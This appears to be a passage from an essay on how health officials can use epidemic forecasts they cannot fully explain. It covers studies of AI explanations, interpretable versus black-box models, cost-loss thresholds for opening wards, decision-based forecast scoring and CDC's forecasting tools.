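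People who saw a formula with only two inputs were better at guessing what apartment prices the model would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. The model's prices were far too high for two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and people who could see the formula corrected these mistakes less than people who couldn't.

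People who could see the formula seem to have had too much to look at. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual layouts, the difference essentially disappeared. People who could see the formula also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they made their own estimate before seeing the model. A health agency could cheaply do both by marking forecasts made in unusual conditions and asking officials for their own estimate first.

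More recent experiments have mostly tested written explanations of AI advice. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people difficult visual puzzles. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation of it, and could change their own answer after seeing each.

| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
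|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy but not confidence, and the explanation did the reverse.

Explanations worked much better in Cohen and colleagues' test with logic questions from the American law-school entrance exam. The AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% of questions right, while those who also saw its explanations got 72.5%. Explanations also helped when the AI was wrong, raising the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 47.5%.

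This is probably because a reader can check a logical argument against the question, step by step. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a consistent result. In a question-answering task, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%. Similarly, an official can check the explanation "Admissions jumped because hospitals sent in their holiday reports late" by phoning the hospitals, but she has no similar way to check a SHAP score of 25.

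Other trials found smaller benefits or none. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But people correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations didn't meaningfully improve accuracy. They made people rely more on the AI's predictions, by at least as much when the predictions were wrong as when they were right. Persuasive explanations also slowed people down.

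Explanations do not always raise confidence either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation and either 5.70 or 5.78 with one, depending on the type of explanation.

None of these participants was deciding how to respond to an epidemic. The closest study seems to be *Protocol-aware epidemic forecasting across heterogeneous public health surveillance systems*, in which 12 public-health practitioners each reviewed 30 past forecasting situations, chosen because they involved problems such as holiday reporting delays. They saw forecasts from three systems, but only the researchers' own system came with a written rationale. If the practitioners preferred that system, the reason could be either the rationale or the forecast, so the study can't show what the rationale contributed.

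*Visualizing epidemiological models for policy* notes that earlier work on presenting models relied on interviews and surveys, and outlines an experiment that would show decision-makers different versions of the same plot. Even teams that worked closely with governments have rarely had time for such tests. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* says that its modellers produced 152 weekly reports but could not formally assess how officials interpreted them. Informal feedback still helped. The modellers drew a few possible epidemic curves over their forecast ranges so that readers wouldn't mistake the edge of a range for a predicted curve.

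A useful trial would give all officials the same forecasts, some badly wrong, but give only half the officials an explanation. The researchers could then compare how many beds each group decided to open. Asking whether officials liked the explanation would not be enough. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart clinicians strongly supported SHAP charts, often because the charts matched their expectations, though one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was.

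### The case for models that people can follow

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on models that people can understand directly, rather than on black boxes explained afterwards. A post-hoc explanation can't match the model perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the original model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

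An explanation can also match a model's predictions while relying on variables the model doesn't use. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a secret formula that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica approximated it with a model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so COMPAS could have produced similar predictions without using race. The SHAP scores for the unused flu tests are wrong for the same reason.

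People can correct a model they understand, which is Rudin's most useful argument for epidemic forecasting. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. The team gained much more by studying interpretable results, which exposed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data were produced. Users can also add information that the model lacks, as the official did with the school holidays. This would be much harder with Charles's models, which averaged 2,326 inputs.

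Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Live forecasting partly supports her, since simple autoregressive models have often done well. But the most accurate COVID-19 case forecasts came from hand-weighted machine-learned models, and an ensemble of AI-written programs ranked first in forecasting the 2025–26 flu season. An official may therefore have to give up some accuracy for a model she can follow. She can also assess a model she can't follow by checking last month's forecasts against hospital admissions, an option that a judge setting bail mostly lacks.

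In *Artificial intelligence for modelling infectious disease epidemics*, an expert perspective in *Nature*, Kraemer, Tsui and colleagues (2025) also want users to be able to interpret a model's predictions. They describe mechanistic models as "explainable by construction" and foundation models (very large pretrained networks) as black boxes. They list explainability first among AI's limitations in this field, arguing that a lack of it restricts what AI models can reveal about transmission and how well they can generalize beyond past data. They also expect AI to have a limited effect on scenario modelling, because mechanistic models capture interventions better.

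The point about interventions is convincing, because an official comparing closure plans needs to see the assumed effect of a closure. The link between explainability and generalization is weaker. A network can fail in an unusual season whether or not anyone understands it, and an SEIR model with a fixed transmission rate failed on later COVID-19 waves even though its equations were easy to read. "Explainable by construction" also describes a three-equation SIR model much better than it describes Report 9's simulation, which has 940 inputs.

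Kraemer and colleagues ask for explainability, but also for good calibration, attention to cause and effect, and benchmarks to build trust in new methods.

### When a readable number is wrong

In the surge from 80 to 120 admissions, Rt was 1.5. If a fifth of last week's admissions went unreported because of a holiday, the true count was 100, so growth was 20%, Rt is 1.2 and the forecast for next week should be 144. Kraemer and colleagues warn that changes in reporting or testing can create such false trends. An official who understood every equation in the renewal model would still get the wrong answer unless she knew about the missing reports.

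Because of the identifiability problem, Rt can also be wrong when the forecast is right. If the counts are complete but each case leads to new cases after half a week instead of a full week, the forecast is still 180, but Rt is only about 1.22. An 18% cut in transmission would then stop the growth, but officials relying on an Rt of 1.5 would aim for a 33% cut.

An adviser who knows the disease could catch this error by asking where the one-week gap came from. A similar error inside a neural network would be much harder to find. Readable parameters are therefore most useful to someone with the training and time to question them, and many health departments have no such person.

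Insisting on an interpretable model would also rule out most ensembles. The median of 20 models has no Rt of its own, and it may come from a different model each week. An official planning next week's hospital beds would give up the kind of forecast with the most consistent record in real time for an explanation she may not be able to check. She has a better reason to insist when deciding whether to close schools, because she can judge a projection of what closure would do only by its assumptions.

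## How can officials act on a forecast they cannot explain?

Officials can act on a forecast they can't explain if the model has been reliable for the kind of decision they face. A hospital manager deciding whether to open a ward needs to know how often a surge followed when the model put the chance at 10% or 30%. She also needs to know the consequences of opening a ward that isn't needed and of failing to open one that is. Health agencies can check a model's past forecasts against what happened for seasonal diseases, because the outcome is known within weeks, but they have no such record when a new disease appears.

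### When to open a ward

Suppose opening an extra ward costs 1, in any unit of money, and facing a surge without it costs 5. Opening the ward averts the whole loss. If the chance of a surge is *p*, waiting costs 5*p* on average, while opening costs 1 whatever happens. The manager should therefore open the ward if *p* is above 20%. For any cost *C* and loss *L*, the rule is to act when

$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

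This is the cost-loss model, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces to work published in 1977. Weather forecasters still use it, for example in *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which covers extreme rain. The manager doesn't need to know how the forecasting model arrived at *p*, but *p* has to be on the right side of the threshold.

| Model's probability | True frequency | Decision | Average cost | Cost of the best decision |
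|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | Wait | 1.5 | 1 |
| 18% | 22% | Wait | 1.1 | 1 |
| 30% | 10% | Open | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 70% | Open | 1 | 1 |

If the model gives a 10% chance and the true frequency is 30%, the manager waits, which costs 0.5 more on average than opening the ward. An error of the same size does no harm when the model gives 50% and the true frequency is 70%, because the manager opens the ward either way.

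A model with a smaller average error can still lead to worse decisions. Suppose 150 patients arrive in a surge and 100 otherwise, and the true chance of a surge is 30%. An overconfident model puts the chance at 10%, so it forecasts 105 patients on average and is off by an average of 17. A well-calibrated model puts it at 30%, so it forecasts 115 and is off by an average of 21. Yet a manager who relies on the overconfident model leaves the ward closed. Average error weights overestimates and underestimates equally, whereas this hospital loses far more when it is unprepared.

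But calibration alone isn't enough. If surges come in 30% of weeks, a model that gives 30% every week is well calibrated, but a manager who followed it would keep the ward open all year at a cost of 1 a week. A better model might correctly give 5% in half the weeks and 55% in the other half. She would then open the ward only in the riskier weeks, and her average cost would fall to 0.625. With perfect foresight it would be 0.3. The better model achieves 54% of the possible saving, a figure weather forecasters call relative economic value.

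*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), another weather study, compares the loss a forecast leads its user to expect with the actual loss. A manager who waits because of the 10% forecast expects an average loss of 0.5, but the actual average is 1.5. A hospital could run the same check on its own past decisions.

A manager can even use a badly calibrated model if she knows its record. If surges have followed 30% of the forecasts that gave them a 10% chance, she can read a 10% forecast as 30% and open the ward. Sesay and colleagues, who compared dengue forecasts in Freetown, similarly advise agencies to set their thresholds by how often past outcomes fell inside a model's predicted ranges, rather than how often they were supposed to. They warn that overconfident models can leave a health service under-prepared.

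The direction of a model's errors also matters. In non-outbreak months, the 90% ranges from one of the Freetown regressions contained only 15 of 26 outcomes one month ahead. But in eight of the 11 misses, the outcome fell below the range, an error that would probably lead to too much preparation rather than too little.

A forecasting record cannot show how much of the loss opening the ward would prevent. If it prevented only half, the threshold for opening it would rise to 40%, and waiting would be the right choice at a true risk of 30%.

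### Scoring forecasts by the decisions they lead to

A hospital may also have to decide how many beds to open. If leaving a patient without a bed is five times as bad as paying for an extra bed, another bed is worth opening when the chance that somebody needs it is above 20%. The hospital should therefore prepare for the 0.8 quantile of the forecast. If it prepared for the median, it would be short of beds about half the time.

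The weighted interval score (WIS) averages a forecast's losses over many quantiles, including low ones that don't matter to this hospital. In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) point out that the usual WIS weights were not based on any particular public-health decision. They recommend building a score from the decision instead. The scorer specifies the loss for each combination of action and outcome, finds the action with the lowest expected loss under the forecast, and scores the forecast by the loss that action would have caused. Every score built this way is proper, so forecasters can't expect to score better by misreporting their beliefs. The method assumes that the action doesn't change the outcome, so it suits decisions about beds and ventilators better than decisions about vaccines.

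Their main example, the allocation score, is for an official who has to divide *K* units of a scarce resource among several places. If place *i* receives *x<sub>i</sub>* units and turns out to need *y<sub>i</sub>*, the score is

$$\sum_i \max(0,\,y_i-x_i)-\max\Big(0,\,\sum_i y_i-K\Big)$$

The first term is the total unmet need. The second is the unmet need that no allocation could have avoided, because there weren't enough units. Suppose an official has ten ventilators, and she follows the forecast and sends two to one town and eight to another. One patient needs a ventilator in the first town and ten do in the second, so two patients go without. One patient would have gone without even with perfect foresight, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1.

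Gerding and colleagues applied this score to forecasts of COVID-19 admissions 14 days ahead during the first Omicron wave. They assumed that an official had 15,000 units of a resource to divide among the states and that each new patient needed one. The table shows some of the averages over 13 weeks. Lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Avoidable unmet need | WIS |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble | 389 | 70 |
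| Division by population | 464 | None |
| Hub's trained ensemble | 483 | 87 |
| Columbia University's model | 502 | 81 |
| Another team's ensemble of hub models | 526 | 67 |
| Baseline | 594 | 93 |

Allocating the resource according to the entry with the best weighted interval score (WIS) would have left more avoidable need unmet than dividing it by population, which requires no forecast. Only the hub's main ensemble did better than dividing by population.

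The two scores ranked the forecasts for January 3, 2022 differently. JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS of ten models, but allocating by its forecasts would have left 1,358 units of avoidable need. Too much would have gone to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan, and too little to Florida and California. Columbia's forecasts were too low overall but better at showing which states would need more than others, and allocating by them would have left 669 units.

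The test covers one wave and an imaginary resource, and the score ignores whether an allocation is fair. The teams also didn't know their forecasts would be scored this way. Gerding and colleagues suggest that hubs announce such a score in advance and ask teams to submit allocations along with their forecasts. This is worth trying, because a ranking by WIS alone could lead an official to choose the wrong model for her decision.

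### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Public live testing is the most important safeguard because it produces the record that the other safeguards depend on. CDC's forecast website lets anyone compare a past forecast with what hospitals later reported.

A live record must be fairly long to reveal an error like the one in the ward example. Suppose a model has given a 10% chance of a surge on 20 separate occasions. If 10% is right, five or more surges will follow only about 4% of the time. If the true frequency is 30%, five or more will follow about 76% of the time, so 20 occasions would usually expose the problem. Twenty neighbouring counties in the same week provide much less evidence, since their epidemics tend to rise together. Sesay and colleagues recommend starting with a silent trial, in which a model makes live forecasts that nobody acts on yet. They also recommend studying whether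 using the forecasts improves outcomes, which accuracy scores don't measure.

The evidence is strongest for ensembles. CDC's influenza ensemble has ranked near the top in live seasons, and in 2025–26 CDC found that it was one of only 12 models to beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. This consistency is valuable because officials have to choose a forecast before the season starts, when they can't know which individual model will perform best. But combining models doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. In the Omicron test, two of the three ensembles did worse than allocating the resource by population.

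CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Emergency Department Visit Percentages* (2026) also warns, alongside the forecasts, that ensembles "may not reliably predict rapid changes in disease trends" and that accuracy had declined during such changes that season. The warning is justified, given how badly the admissions ensemble did around that winter's peak. It would be more useful if it included a number, such as the share of outcomes that fell inside the 95% range in past weeks of rapid growth. A manager could then tell how much to adjust the probability she uses.

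Human review is most clearly useful for catching bad data. Before CDC publishes its weekly estimates of Rt, software scans the records of emergency visits for sudden changes in reporting. According to CDC's *Behind the Model*, the agency may then drop one or two odd values, exclude certain hospitals or publish no estimate until the problem is resolved. Staff also check for estimates that look unstable or unusually uncertain. A reviewer doesn't need to understand the model to notice that a hospital has stopped reporting. However, CDC doesn't report how many errors these checks have prevented.

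The European Commission's Joint Research Centre considers human oversight essential before anyone uses a different kind of tool in real disease surveillance. Its *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (August 2026) describes exploratory research on using AI to gather scattered information about outbreaks, which AI could do faster than people could by hand. Consoli, Bertolini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Health Perspectives*, a report from the same centre, likewise conclude that generative AI shouldn't displace human responsibility for public health.

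That advice is sensible for AI summaries, because a reviewer can check a summary against the original reports. It is not evidence that human review makes forecasts more accurate, since a reviewer can't yet check a forecast against next month's admissions. An agency could test whether review helps by recording both the model's probability and the official's own whenever she overrules the model, then scoring both against the outcome.

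### Publishing Rt beside the forecast

Sesay and colleagues propose a compromise between accuracy and interpretability, which they call dual reporting. An agency would plan from the best statistical or deep-learning forecast and publish it alongside mechanistic estimates such as Rt. They advise treating Rt cautiously when checks show the mechanistic model is unstable.

Dual reporting requires an Rt that responds to current data, so their own renewal model, which uses a fixed seasonal Rt, would be a poor choice.

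CDC tested Rt estimates of that kind with New Mexico's health department. CDC's *Partnership Spotlight* reports that the estimates showed increases in COVID-19 before the surveillance data did, and confirmed that falling emergency visits reflected a real decline in transmission. This supports publishing Rt, but CDC was evaluating its own tool, and the results don't show that officials decide better when they see both numbers.

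The Rt estimate is probably most useful when it conflicts with the forecast. If the forecast gives a surge a 5% chance while Rt is clearly above 1, somebody should check the data before the manager decides to wait. Agreement is less informative, because both numbers may come from the same incomplete reports.

### CDC's local forecasting site

In early October 2026, CDC launched a website that shows local trends in COVID-19, influenza and RSV. It gives the probability that infections are growing in each Health Service Area, which is one or more neighbouring counties that are fairly self-contained for hospital care. WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026) reports CDC's claim that the tool identifies peaks earlier than previous approaches, by two to three weeks for states and up to a week and a half for communities.

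The site's method is mostly statistical. A model fits a smooth curve to daily emergency visits, estimates how many recent visits are still unreported and projects visits for the next two weeks. Each area's estimate also uses data from other areas, with more weight on neighbours linked by commuting. CDC then shifts the curve back by the average delay between infection and emergency visit, and uses the renewal equation to convert it into Rt. Because the site's Rt is largely derived from a statistical forecast, it can't serve as an independent mechanistic check on such a forecast.

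CDC adopted this method in June 2026, replacing a semi-mechanistic model that produced estimates only for whole states. In the 2024–25 season, the new method's one-week-ahead predictions were at least as good as the old one's. That is good evidence for the change, but it doesn't test the claim about identifying peaks weeks earlier. Users would also benefit from knowing how often infections grew in areas where the site reported an 80% chance of growth.

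The probability of growth is more robust than Rt. If infections are growing steadily, Rt is above 1. The assumed time between one infection and the next affects only how far above 1 it is. A sudden change in the share of infected people who go to an emergency department could still make the model's estimates wrong.

A high probability of growth doesn't mean a surge is coming. Halliburton (2026), in *CDC launches new respiratory virus tracker to predict local outbreaks*, reports that the tracker gave influenza in Missouri a growth probability of over 99%. Only 34 people were admitted to hospital with influenza there in the first week of October. The manager can't compare that 99% with her 20% threshold, which is for a surge large enough to need the ward. CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* makes the same distinction and advises readers to use the trends alongside measures of how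 much illness there is.

The site's labels can also mislead. CDC calls a trend "not changing" whenever the probability of growth is between 25% and 75%. Some counties in central Missouri had that label for influenza when the probability of growth was 58%, which may only mean that the direction was uncertain. An official who should act whenever the probability of growth is above 20% would have to act in every area labelled "not changing", so she should use the probabilities instead.

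### When the disease is new

A model's long record of forecasting influenza is weak evidence of how it will perform on a new virus. That record comes from a familiar disease, a partly immune population and established reporting, all of which may be different in a new outbreak. This is a serious objection to relying on track records, because officials badly need forecasts when a new virus appears.

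An official can understand an SEIR model's equations on the first day of an outbreak and still not know whether to trust its forecast. Early counts don't determine R0 or the height of the peak, and the model, like a neural network, has no track record on the new disease. Its advantage is that advisers can change an assumption, such as how long people stay infectious, and see whether the best decision changes.

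Developers can build a partial track record for a method by testing it on diseases it wasn't trained on, as the hybrid model HG-DCM was tested on mpox. The strength of that record depends on the number of new diseases it includes, not the number of forecasts, and so far there have been few such diseases.

Live scoring can also begin in the first week and can expose a bad model quickly, though showing that a model is reliable takes much longer. If a model's 95% ranges were reliable and its weekly errors unrelated, the ranges would miss three or more of the first four outcomes in only about one in 2,000 outbreaks. Errors in consecutive weeks are usually related, which makes so many misses weaker evidence against the model, but they would still be a good reason to stop using it.

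In the meantime, the manager can compare the consequences of each possible mistake, even if her advisers can agree only that the chance of a surge is between 10% and 60%.

| | Cost if the chance is 10% | Cost if the chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Open the ward | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 3 |

Opening the ward costs at most 0.5 more than waiting, while waiting could cost 2 more than opening, so a cautious manager would open it without trusting any model's exact probability. This reasoning is the best reply to the objection, but it works only when preparing costs much less than being unprepared. Closing schools for months is expensive even if no surge comes, so officials considering it need scenario projections with assumptions they can question.
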